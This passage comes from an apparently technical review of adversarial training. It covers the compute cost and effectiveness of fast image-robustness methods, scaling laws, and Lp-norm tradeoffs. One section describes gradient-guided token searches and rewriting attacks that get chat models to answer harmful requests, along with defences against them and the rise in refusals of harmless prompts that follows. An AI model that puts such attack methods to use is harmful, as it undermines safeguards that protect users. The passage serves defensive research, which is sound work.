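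In practice, SORA replaces α with 0.02, uses a running average of the ratio r, and caps the step α* at twice the budget. With ε = 8/255, the cap is 16/255, and the step is shorter than that only when the average ratio falls below about 0.68. The step is 10.2/255 at a ratio of 0.5 and 5.1/255 at zero. SORA uses gradients from one batch to set the step for the next, which avoids extra passes but assumes that the loss has similar curvature across batches.

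The table gives Teymourian and colleagues' counts of forward/backward passes per batch and epoch, memory scaling, and AutoAttack results on PreActResNet-18.

| Training method | Passes | Memory grows with | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/1 | batch | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| FGSM | 2/2 | batch | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Random-start FGSM | 2/2 | batch | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| N-FGSM | 2/2 | batch | 44.0% | 1.9% |
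| GradAlign | 3/2 | about 3 × batch | 42.5% | 0.8% |
| Free, m = 8 | 8/8, fewer epochs | batch | 42.2% | 31.6% |
| SORA | 2/2 | batch | 43.8% | 35.5% |
| Two-step PGD | 3/3 | batch | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| Ten-step PGD | 11/11 | batch | 46.2% | 50.7% |

SORA's advantage depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 it did no better than N-FGSM, and α* stayed at its cap for nearly the whole run, so the adaptive step made little difference. On PathMNIST it avoided the collapse that affected most other two-pass methods, and removing the adaptive step lowered accuracy under PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. But under AutoAttack, two-step PGD, which uses one more pass, was five points more accurate than SORA, and ten-step PGD was 15 points more accurate.

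Teymourian and colleagues chose two of SORA's settings on PathMNIST, which may favour it in that comparison. They also tried other settings for several competitors. The best N-FGSM setting reached 37.1% accuracy under PGD, below SORA's 43.6%. SORA is sensitive to its settings too. Raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 cut its accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST from 45.6% to 19.9%.

Some fast methods save computation but use more memory than PGD, because they store information for every training image. One of them, FGSM-PGI, used 18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet in Pan and Yao's benchmark, while PGD used 4.5 GB. PGD runs its steps one after another and needs little more memory than ordinary training.

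### Householder expansions without input gradients

Johnson and Rim avoid the search altogether. Their method applies to networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. For any given vector z, a ReLU has the same effect as subtracting a single projection:

ReLU(z) = z − v(v · z)

Here v is the unit vector along z − |z|. If z = (2, −1, −2), v points along (0, −1, −2), and the formula gives (2, 0, 0). The name comes from Householder reflections, which flip a vector across a plane. For a given z, taking absolute values is such a reflection, and a ReLU averages z with its reflection.

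At each layer, the method takes the correction ReLU(z) − z, here (0, 1, 2), and passes it through the remaining layers with their ReLUs removed. This gives a direction in which the network's output may be sensitive. The training loss then penalises the network if moving its output along that direction would change the predicted class. The weight update still needs an ordinary backward pass, but the method never computes a gradient with respect to the input.

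An epoch on MNIST took 12.7 seconds, about as long as ordinary training plus 2.8 PGD steps. Forty-step PGD training took 8.7 times as long. The saving would shrink in a deeper network because the extra forward computation grows with the number of layers.

The factor of 8.7 also does not account for the number of runs. Johnson and Rim trained from 25 random initialisations for up to 70 epochs each and kept the network with the best validation accuracy. At 12.7 seconds per epoch, the 25 runs could take 6.2 hours, while a single 70-epoch run with forty-step PGD would take 2.1 hours.

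The Householder method matched PGD training only for very small perturbations. With an L2 budget of 2% of the image's norm, both methods gave 99.0% accuracy (using forty-step PGD), but a network with no adversarial training already had 98.6%. At 7.5%, the budget used for PGD training, the Householder network had 94.9% accuracy, 1.7 points less than the forty-step network. At 15%, it had 60.3%, 15.7 points less. Larger perturbations switch more ReLUs on or off, so directions computed at the original image become less accurate.

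### Attacking only part of each batch

Data selection keeps the full PGD attack but uses it on fewer images. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) attacks a fraction ρ of each batch. Its better selection rule uses the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Images with margins close to zero are near a decision boundary and are more likely to be selected. For the first two epochs, while the margins are still unreliable, the method selects images at random.

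Ye and colleagues estimate that this cuts the cost of PGD by a factor of 1/ρ. That is correct for the attack, but every image still needs a pass for the weight update. If the network trains once on each image, either clean or attacked, the number of passes per image is:

full PGD training: 1 + K

partial PGD training: 1 + ρK

With K = 10 and ρ = 0.25, the number of attack passes falls from 10 to 2.5, a factor of 4, and the total falls from 11 to 3.5, a factor of 3.1. Ye and colleagues' version needs slightly more passes because it trains on every clean image as well as the attacked copies of the selected ones. Its total is 1 + ρ(K + 1) passes, or 3.75 in this example.

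The measured saving was much smaller. Training on CIFAR-10 took 198.5 minutes instead of 255.6, a speedup of 1.29 times, although the paper describes it as nearly 2. If attack time fell in proportion to the number of images attacked, the attack took only 76 of the original 255.6 minutes, and removing it completely would have made training only 1.4 times as fast. But smaller groups of images may use the processor less efficiently, in which case the attack took up more of the original time.

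Ye and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 40.3% accuracy under 40-step PGD when they used margin to select which training images to attack, compared with 38.0% when they attacked every image and 30.2% when they chose images at random. Choosing the right images therefore seems to help. But the network trained with every image attacked was weak for a ResNet-18 at this perturbation budget, since Teymourian and colleagues' version had 51.0% under ten-step PGD. Ye and colleagues' test attack may also have been weak, because their clean-trained network kept 11.6% accuracy, where similar networks usually fall to zero. They list AutoAttack among their tests but give no results for it. It's not clear that selection would still match full PGD training if both the baseline and the test attack were stronger.

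### Performance under other norms

Most of the evidence for these shortcuts, including Ye and colleagues' experiments and the results in Pan and Yao's benchmark, comes from training and testing under L∞. SORA also has an L2 version, which steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign. It reached 53.7% under PGD on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5, but it was trained separately for L2, so the result doesn't show how well the L∞ version would resist L2 attacks.

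Searching the same set of perturbations faster doesn't add protection against perturbations outside it. N-FGSM and SORA go beyond the nominal budget during training, but they still limit the change to each colour value. SORA's limit is 24/255, or about 0.09, so an attack that changes a few pixels by 0.3 each is outside its range.

Johnson and Rim tested their networks under a different norm. They trained the PGD networks with L2 attacks and then attacked all the networks under L∞. The table gives their accuracy on MNIST.

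| L∞ budget | No adversarial training | Householder | Three-step PGD | Forty-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| 0.10 | 25.0% | 70.1% | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| 0.15 | 0.0% | 12.6% | 38.4% | 47.8% |

Some of the protection carried over, but the methods that use less compute fell further behind as the budget grew. This was partly because of the change of norm and partly because the attacks were larger than those in training. An L∞ budget of 0.10 allows a perturbation with an L2 size of up to 2.8, about four times the L2 budget used in training.

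## The cost for large image datasets and language models

On current hardware, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually takes hours, even with ten attack steps. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, about 26 times as many as CIFAR-10, and they are larger. Large language models need far more computation still. Gradient-based attacks multiply the work per training step by a similar factor in each case, but an eightfold increase is a bigger obstacle when ordinary training already needs a cluster of processors.

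### ImageNet training

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first use of multi-step PGD training on ImageNet. The training ran on 53 machines, including three spares. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) used 30 attack steps per batch and an L∞ budget of 16 on the 256-level pixel scale. Training on 128 Nvidia V100 processors took 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and 52 hours for a ResNet-152, or about 4,900 and 6,700 GPU-hours.

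The 110 epochs of training, at 31 passes per image, required 4.4 billion forward-backward passes, 53 times as many as Jung and Szyller's CIFAR-10 run. Without the attack, training the ResNet-152 on the same processors would have taken under two hours if training time were proportional to the number of passes.

The ResNet-152 had 52.5% accuracy under a ten-step attack. Adding blocks that smooth noise in the network's intermediate features raised this to 55.7%, but accuracy fell to 42.6% when the attack ran for 2,000 steps. These figures are not comparable with current ones because each attack aimed for one randomly chosen wrong class. Such attacks are usually easier to resist than attacks that succeed with any wrong class.

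Researchers soon looked for ways to use less compute. Shafahi and colleagues used their "free" method to train an ImageNet network in two days on four P100 processors, or 192 GPU-hours. The network had 40% accuracy under PGD, though the attack settings differed from Xie and colleagues'. Compute still limits such experiments. *Generalist++* (2025) cut the attack from ten steps to three for its ImageNet runs, which reduced the number of passes per image from eleven to four.

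### A scaling law for robust accuracy

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined how much extra computation improves robustness, using more than 230 training runs on CIFAR-10. The runs used eight wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million weights, and between 5 million and 100 million training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the runs used to fit the scaling law used synthetic images instead, which the researchers generated at seven quality levels. Every run used ten-step PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

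They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which gives a more precise multiplier than counting passes. An attack step needs a gradient only for the image, so its backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass. In ordinary training, the backward pass also computes gradients for the weights and takes about twice as much. Ten attack steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, therefore take as much computation as 20 forward passes. The rest of the training step, which uses both clean and attacked images, adds the equivalent of seven more. The total is 27 forward passes, nine times the three for an ordinary training step.

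With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training images, including repeats, the whole run takes:

FLOPs ≈ 7822 · N · D

The usual estimate for ordinary language-model training is 6ND, where D counts tokens (words or pieces of words). The constant here is much larger, partly because of the attack and partly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in an image.

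Bartoldson and colleagues fitted this relation to the loss on test images:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows, while E remains however large both become. For perfect synthetic images, the fit gave A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. For images from their best generator, B falls to about 7.5 and E rises to about 0.56. A separate fit converts loss into robust accuracy:

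robust accuracy ≈ 1.26 − 0.75L

Their best network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images. The formula gives a loss of 0.059 + 0.075 + 0.56 ≈ 0.69, which corresponds to about 74% robust accuracy. The network actually reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, three points above the result they had set out to beat, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images. (The fit predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is typically about a point higher than under AutoAttack.)

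This run took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs. A single H100, a recent data-centre processor, would need about 39 days to do that much computation at the speed Bartoldson and colleagues assume in their projections. The run used about a thirtieth of the computation they estimate for training Llama-7B, a language model with 6.7 billion weights, on a trillion tokens.

Part of the gain came from a better balance between network size and data. With the same computation as the earlier record run, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59%, about one percentage point more than the earlier network with 267 million. The fit implies that network size and the amount of data should grow at roughly the same rate when the synthetic images are good.

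Further gains would take far more computation. With the best balance of N and D, the part of the loss that scaling can remove shrinks in proportion to FLOPs^(−0.12). Ten times the computation removes about a quarter of this part, and halving it takes roughly 370 times the computation. For the best network, this part amounts to about ten points of accuracy, so gaining five points would take around 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, more than ten times the estimate for Llama-7B.

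With unlimited computation, the formula predicts a maximum of about 84% with the best generator's images and 90% with perfect ones. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take 10³⁰ FLOPs even with perfect images, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top processors. This estimate extrapolates about nine orders of magnitude beyond their largest run and assumes the same kind of network and training method throughout, so the exact figure is unreliable. The slow growth within the tested range is better supported.

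People may not classify much more than 90% of attacked images correctly. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the best network. Assuming they would have classified the rest correctly, their average accuracy was 90.5%. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the researchers classed 727 of the images as invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Excluding these images raised the network's accuracy to 79.5%. The study was small, but it suggests that an L∞ budget of 8/255 doesn't always preserve the correct label, and that defenders may use some of their computation training networks to give labels that no longer fit the images.

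### The leading image classifiers in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives its leading results as of July:

| Dataset | L∞ budget | Leading network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.8% | 62.12% |

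The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better networks may exist elsewhere. Both leading networks use MeanSparse, which filters a network's intermediate features after training. The CIFAR-10 leader has the same architecture and almost the same clean accuracy as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. It is very probably that network with the filter added. If so, nearly all of its computation was used in that network's training run, which took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

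The ImageNet leader's computation is harder to estimate. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used a robust Swin-L, a large transformer for images, that had trained for 300 epochs. According to the paper, some other leaderboard entries build on that network or a similar one. If the leader is among them, its training took 1.5 billion passes if the attack used three steps, or 4.2 billion if it used ten. The larger figure is close to the total for Xie and colleagues' networks in 2018.

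Robustness still lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel found that the 30 robust ImageNet networks on the leaderboard had clean accuracy 8.5 points lower, on average, than ordinarily trained networks with the same architecture.

### Why text makes the search more expensive

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient measures how the loss would change if an embedding changed slightly. But an attacker who can only enter text has to replace one token with another, which usually changes the embedding by a large amount. The gradient may predict the effect of such a large change poorly. Text attacks can therefore use gradients to shortlist replacements, but then have to run the model on many of them to find out which work.

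*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the amount of computation. For a model with N weights and a text of T tokens, a forward pass takes about 2NT operations, and so does a backward pass that computes gradients only for the input. One PGD step on the embeddings therefore takes about 4NT operations. Each iteration of the text search in the paper's experiments tests 128 candidates, so it takes about 260NT operations, or 65 times as many.

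### Three ways to organise the training

He and colleagues compared defences for language models that classify text, for example by deciding whether a film review is positive.

R2D2 trains on actual attack text. It searches for adversarial texts in rounds and stores them in a pool for reuse during training, so it doesn't need a new search for every weight update. Even so, the search accounted for more than 97% of its computation. Reusing each text more often reduces the computation per training example, but the stored attacks become outdated as the weights change.

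Continuous adversarial training (CAT) avoids the text search by running PGD on the embeddings, within an L2 budget. Latent adversarial training (LAT) does the same with hidden states at a chosen layer. Its backward passes can stop at that layer, which saves some work. With k attack steps and ρ for the share of layers after the attacked one, the costs per text are:

ordinary training of all weights: 6NT

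CAT: (4k + 8)NT

LAT: (2(k + 3) + 2kρ + 8)NT

He and colleagues' own method makes LAT cheaper in two ways. It leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trains only a small correction to the hidden states, limited to 64 directions (its rank). It also runs the attack on a surrogate, a copy of the model without the neurons that matter least to the loss. The parts that remain are meant to be the circuit that the attack acts on. With ρᵣ for the share of layers after the correction and s for the share of weights the surrogate keeps, the cost is:

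low-rank defence: (4 + 4ρᵣ + 2k(1 + ρ)s)NT

The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews of up to 512 tokens. Attack success is the share of correctly classified reviews that the model misclassified after a gradient-guided search added ten tokens.

| Training | Trillion FLOPs per text | Multiple of ordinary training | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 97% |
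| R2D2 | 3,750 | 163 | 58% |
| CAT, k = 10 | 184.5 | 8.0 | 8% |
| LAT, k = 8 | 167.0 | 7.2 | 2% |
| Low-rank defence, k = 8 | 139.8 | 6.1 | 15% |

CAT and LAT increase computation by about as much as PGD does for images, whereas R2D2 adds far more. R2D2 also gave this model the least protection, even though it trained on the same kind of attack used in the test. It ran for only five rounds, and He and colleagues note that more rounds might improve it.

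The low-rank defence used 29.6% fewer FLOPs than LAT on average across three models. The reduction on Llama was only 16%, which fits the formula only if the surrogate kept all its weights. Removing a quarter of the neurons in the layers that He et al. prune would reduce the computation to about 120 trillion FLOPs. Measured time per step fell by 32% on Pythia-1.4B but by only 13% on Qwen2.5-3B. Memory use fell by more, from 25.4 to 11.0 GB on Pythia and from 56.4 to 14.8 GB on Qwen.

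The surrogate has to stay close to the full model. On Pythia, removing a quarter of these neurons raised attack success after training from 26% to 33%, removing half raised it to 89%, and removing a quarter at random raised it to 95%. As with single-step methods for images, an attack that takes little compute is useful in training only if its perturbations also damage the model being defended.

These methods need only modest compute in absolute terms because they only fine-tune an existing model. Training Llama-3.1-8B with LAT on 20,000 texts would take about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, roughly 1/12,000 of the estimate for training Llama-7B from scratch. Applying the same multiplier to the original training would take far more compute.

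### Avoiding the attack search

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) train chat models to refuse harmful requests without running an attack on every batch. They find a direction in the hidden states that the model relies on to refuse, remove it, and train the model to refuse without it. They repeat this process so that suppressing one direction no longer disables refusal.

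The method needs about two forward and two backward passes per weight update. Coalson and Hong, using counts from an earlier paper, say that CAT and LAT need eleven of each, and conclude that their method takes about 5.5 times less compute. This assumes that an attack step takes as much compute as a full training pass. By He and colleagues' formulas, ten attack steps and one full pass take 46NT and two full passes take 12NT, so the saving is closer to a factor of four. The comparison also covers only a single update, and their method needs up to ten rounds of fine-tuning.

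In tests on five models with six kinds of text attack, it was at least as robust as CAT and LAT. On average, 1.6% of harmful requests succeeded against it, compared with 4.5% after CAT and 2.1% after LAT. The difference from LAT was not statistically significant.

### From embedding perturbations to text attacks

CAT and LAT train models against small changes to embeddings or hidden states. A text attack replaces, adds or rearranges tokens, which may change the embeddings or hidden states by much more than training allowed. Resistance to one kind of change therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to the other, but some of it often carries over. On film reviews, LAT reduced the success rate of the gradient-guided text attack from at least 97% to between 2% and 14% on all three of He and colleagues' models.

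Coalson and Hong's results show that the kind of text attack matters. The table shows their figures averaged over five chat models. In the rewriting attack, another language model repeatedly rephrases the request. The last row gives results for 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| | Original model | After CAT | After LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided text search succeeds | 44.2% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
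| Rewriting attack succeeds | 23.9% | 17.7% | 9.3% |
| Model answers harmless prompts | 92.4% | 46.4% | 61.2% |

CAT eliminated 86% of the gradient-guided search's successes but only 26% of the rewriting attack's. On Llama2-7B, the rewriting attack's success rate rose from 11% to 31% after CAT. A rewritten request can differ from the original in every token, so it has little in common with a small change to the original embeddings.

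Some of the apparent protection probably comes from the models refusing more requests of every kind. After CAT, they answered only about half as many of the harmless prompts as before. This is the language-model equivalent of losing clean accuracy, and attack success rates don't measure it.

Protection can also fail when the text is short. He and colleagues tested Pythia-1.4B on PasswordMatch, a synthetic task with inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens, so the ten added tokens were a large change. The gradient-guided attack succeeded 92% of the time without a defence, 88% after LAT, which trains on hidden-state perturbations, and only 4% after R2D2, which trains on actual attack text. But R2D2 took 5.7 times as much computation as LAT for the same model on film reviews.

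## Why resistance under one norm does not carry over to another

Training against one norm leaves out many perturbations that another norm allows. The features that best resist one kind of perturbation may also be the easiest to override with another.

### The shapes of norm balls

The perturbations within a budget form a norm ball. With two values to change, the L∞ ball is a square, the L2 ball is a disc and the L1 ball is a square standing on one corner. These shapes overlap heavily in two dimensions, but they overlap much less for a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values. The table compares some perturbations of such an image, whose values lie between 0 and 1, with a set of budgets that *S2O* (2026) uses to test CIFAR-10 networks.

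| Perturbation | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 |
| One value changes by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twelve values change by 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |
| Every value changes by 1/256 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 12 |
| Budget | 0.031 | 1.5 | 12 |

An L∞ attacker can change every value a little, which adds up to eight times the L1 budget. An L1 attacker can change a single value by 1, using only a twelfth of the L1 budget, and this is about 32 times the L∞ budget. Neither ball contains the other. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, give the general condition for an image with d values:

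ε∞ < ε₁ < d · ε∞

With an L∞ budget of 0.031 and an L1 budget of 12, neither ball contains the other. The L∞ ball would contain the L1 ball if the L1 budget were below 0.031, and the L1 ball would contain the L∞ ball if the L1 budget were above 96.

Resistance does carry over when one budget includes every perturbation the other allows. *S2O* also tests an L∞ budget of 2/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5. The largest change the L∞ budget allows, 2/255 to every value, has an L2 size of 0.43, so a network that resists every L2 perturbation up to 0.5 also resists every L∞ perturbation up to 2/255.

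When neither norm's ball contains the other's, complete resistance under one norm guarantees little resistance under the other. Complete resistance under L∞ at 8/255 guarantees resistance under L1 only up to 0.031, less than a three-hundredth of the L1 budget of 12. Complete resistance under L1 at 12 guarantees resistance under L∞ only up to 12/3,072, just under 1/255.

Even resisting both attacks guarantees little under L2. Croce and Hein calculated the largest L2 ball that fits inside the L1 and L∞ balls taken together:

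ε₂ = √(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1))

For the budgets in the table, this is 0.22. A linear classifier does better because its flat boundary can't bend into the gaps between the two balls. Its guarantee is about √(ε₁ε∞), or 0.61, still well below the L2 budget of 1.5.

In practice, attacks find adversarial examples in the parts of the balls that don't overlap. Croce and Hein attacked normally trained networks on four image datasets under L1 and L∞, with budgets of 2 and 2/255 respectively on CIFAR-10. No adversarial example from either attack fell within the other norm's budget.

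The same geometry helps explain why resistance did not carry over in the MNIST classifier that Stutz and colleagues trained with an L∞ budget of 0.3. An L2 budget of 3 lets an attacker turn nine black pixels white, and each of those changes is more than three times the largest change allowed in training.

### The distance to a flat boundary

A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each input value and b is a constant. The sign of the score determines the class, so the boundary lies where the score is zero. The distance from x to the boundary, measured in the Lp norm, is:

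distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

Lq is called the dual norm of Lp. L1 and L∞ are dual to each other, and L2 is its own dual. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm of w as the largest value that |w·δ| can reach when δ has size at most 1. A perturbation of size s can therefore change the score by at most s times the dual norm of w. To reach the boundary, the attacker has to change the score by |w·x + b|.

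*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives, for each norm, the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary. Under L1, the attacker changes only the value with the largest weight. Under L∞, the attacker changes every value by the same amount, as in the fast gradient sign method.

Two linear classifiers for the 3,072-value image show how much the norm matters. A one-value classifier gives a single value a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. An averaging classifier gives every value a weight of 1/3,072.

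| Classifier | Score | L∞ distance | L2 distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Averaging | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.8 | 154 |

The one-value classifier's weights have a size of 1 in every norm, so all its distances equal its score. The averaging classifier's weights have an L1 norm of 1, so its L∞ distance is 0.05/1 = 0.05. The same weights have an L∞ norm of 1/3,072, so its L1 distance is 0.05 × 3,072 ≈ 154.

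With the budgets from the first table, the one-value classifier easily resists L∞ attacks but fails under L1. The averaging classifier resists both, but only narrowly under L∞. If the averaging classifier's score were 0.03, an L∞ attack would succeed, but an L1 attack would still need a perturbation of size 92, more than seven times the budget.

### Even weights or few weights

The formula also shows what a defender should do about each attack. An L1 attacker is limited by the largest weight, so the defender should spread the weights evenly. An L∞ attacker benefits from the sum of all the weights, so the defender should rely on few values. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, measure how evenly a classifier spreads its weights:

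E = ‖w‖₁ / (d · ‖w‖∞)

E ranges from 1/d, when only one weight is non-zero, to 1, when all weights are equal in size. By the distance formula, d · E also equals the L1 distance divided by the L∞ distance. This ratio is 1 for the one-value classifier and 3,072 for the averaging classifier.

Demontis and colleagues draw on an earlier result about support vector machines, a standard linear classifier. Training one against worst-case perturbations of limited total size is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the dual norm of its weights. The right penalty against L1 attacks is therefore on the largest absolute weight, which evens the weights out, while the right penalty against L∞ attacks is on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many of them to zero.

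Five penalties were tested on a spam filter with 200 word features and on a detector of malicious PDF files with 114 keyword counts. The attackers concentrated their changes on a few features, as L1 attackers do. When they changed more features, the classifier with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly, as the theory predicts.

### From linear classifiers to networks

For very small budgets, a neural network behaves much like a linear classifier, with the gradient of the loss playing the role of the weights. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, write the average worst-case loss as:

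worst-case loss ≈ clean loss + ε · E[‖g‖_q]

Here g is the input gradient, and E[…] is again an average over the data. Resisting L∞ attacks therefore requires a gradient with a small L1 norm, and resisting L1 attacks requires one with a small L∞ norm. Making the whole gradient smaller helps with both. The two goals conflict only if telling the classes apart requires a gradient of a certain size.

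Larger perturbations can reach curved parts of the boundary, where the linear approximation fails. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) plots the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool the classifier at each budget. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses this curve, and the same inputs are the most vulnerable under every norm. For the averaging classifier, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.01 succeeds on exactly the same images as one with an L1 budget of 31. When the boundary is curved, the curves for different norms can have different shapes, and then no single factor converts budgets from one norm to another.

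The most robust boundary can also differ between norms. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) considers two classes of points on two spheres, one inside the other. Under L2, the most robust boundary is a third sphere halfway between them. Under L∞, it has a different shape, and its closest point is much nearer to the data in L2 distance. This distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d as the number of input values d grows, and √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. A classifier with the best L∞ boundary can therefore be fragile under L2 even if its training had no flaw.

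### A task where no classifier can resist both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that resistance under two norms can be completely incompatible. They call two kinds of perturbation mutually exclusive if every classifier's average error under the two attacks is at least 1/C, where C is the number of classes. With two classes, the threshold is 1/2, the error rate of random guessing. (With more classes, guessing does worse than the threshold, so the definition is most natural for two.)

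Their example uses a distribution that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, designed to study the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, and d weak ones:

y = +1 or −1, with equal probability

x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

x₁, …, x_d are independent draws from N(yη, 1), with η = α/√d

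N(yη, 1) is the normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, and α is a positive constant. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and α is 3, so η is 0.03. The sign of one weak feature then matches the label only 51.2% of the time, but the sign of the sum of all 10,000 matches it 99.9% of the time. If p₀ is 0.95, the strong feature alone matches it 95% of the time.

A classifier can rely on either source of information. The table shows its accuracy under an L∞ budget of 2η (here 0.06) and an L1 budget of 2.

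| Classifier uses | Clean | Under L∞ | Under L1 | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% | 52.5% |
| Sum of weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| Nothing (always answers +1) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An L∞ attacker who can change each feature by at most 0.06 can't flip the strong feature, which is 1 or −1. But shifting every weak feature by 0.06 moves their means from 0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse, so they point to the wrong class. An L1 attacker can flip the strong feature with a total change of 2, but the same change barely affects the sum of the weak features, which is typically around 300 in size.

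Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1 states that no combination of features avoids the problem:

**With an L∞ budget of 2η and an L1 budget of 2, the average adversarial error of any classifier on this distribution is at least 1/2.**

Union accuracy is therefore at most 50%, because an attacker who can choose the more damaging norm for each input does at least as well as the average of the two attacks.

### The proof, step by step

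The proof uses one fixed perturbation for each norm. Both depend on the input and its label, but not on the classifier.

1. The L∞ attacker adds −2yη to every weak feature and leaves the strong feature alone. The weak features then have exactly the distribution of the opposite class.
2. The L1 attacker adds −2x₀ to the strong feature and leaves the weak features alone. The strong feature then has exactly the distribution of the opposite class.
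3. Take an input from class +1 after the L∞ attack. Its strong feature follows the distribution of class +1 and its weak features follow that of class −1. An input from class −1 after the L1 attack has the same combination. No classifier can distinguish the two, although their correct labels differ.
4. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on this combination. Let b be the probability that it answers +1 on the reverse combination, where the strong feature follows class −1 and the weak features follow class +1.
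5. Under the L∞ attack, the classifier is correct with probability a on class +1 and 1 − b on class −1. Its accuracy is ½(1 + a − b).
6. Under the L1 attack, it is correct with probability b on class +1 and 1 − a on class −1. Its accuracy is ½(1 + b − a).
7. The two accuracies add up to exactly 1, so their average is 1/2. A stronger attack within the same budgets can only lower it.

For example, a classifier with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 has 85% accuracy under this L∞ attack and 15% under this L1 attack. Raising one accuracy lowers the other by the same amount. The argument holds for any classifier, so a larger network, more training images or a longer attack during training wouldn't remove this tradeoff.

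The proof also covers L2. The attack on the strong feature changes a single value by 2, a change of size 2 in every norm, so the bound still holds if an L2 budget of 2 replaces the L1 budget. In the example above, the sum of the weak features would resist an L2 attack of that size on 84% of inputs, but a classifier that relies on it has almost no resistance under L∞. Tramèr and Boneh also extend their analysis to other pairs of dual norms.

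### How the result depends on the budgets

A modest reduction in one budget can remove the impossibility. In another theorem, Tramèr and Boneh set α to 2 and p₀ to about 0.977, cut the L∞ budget from 2η to 1.5η and raised the L1 budget from 2 to 3. With 10,000 weak features, this classifier has a union error of at most 35%:

sign(3 · sign(x₀) + (2/√d) · (x₁ + … + x_d))

Using sign(x₀) works because its value can only be +1 or −1. An L1 attacker can flip it but gains nothing by pushing x₀ further past zero, and the weak features then outweigh the flipped one on most inputs. Under an L∞ attack, the strong feature stays intact and compensates for most of the damage to the weak ones.

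An attacker who mixes the two kinds of perturbation can still defeat every classifier at these budgets. The attacker uses a third of the L1 budget to set x₀ to zero and two thirds of the L∞ budget to shift the mean of each weak feature to zero. The perturbed input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than 50%. A classifier that resists perturbations under each norm separately may therefore not resist a combination of them. Tramèr and Boneh also proved that a linear classifier that resists each separately does resist the combination, so no linear classifier could have achieved the 35%.

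### Changes that a norm doesn't capture

Resistance to small pixel changes can also conflict with resistance to other transformations. Tramèr and Boneh arranged the features in a grid and let the attacker shift the strong feature by up to three pixels in each direction, giving it 49 possible positions. With at least 200 weak features and α = 2, one classifier can keep its error below 10% under L∞ attacks, and another can do so under shifts. But any single classifier has an error of at least about 42.5% when averaged over the two attacks.

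Xie, He and Fang found a milder conflict between Lp perturbations and colour changes. Suppose an image has two values and a network needs a gradient g with g·u ≥ 1 to separate the classes, where u = (0.6, 0.8). The shortest such gradient is u, which has length 1. If the network should ignore changes to the first value because they are colour shifts, the first entry of g must be zero, and the shortest gradient becomes (0, 1.25). A small L2 attack then raises the loss 25% more. This analysis applies only to small perturbations and assumes that colour carries some of the information the network needs.

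### Whether natural images have the same conflict

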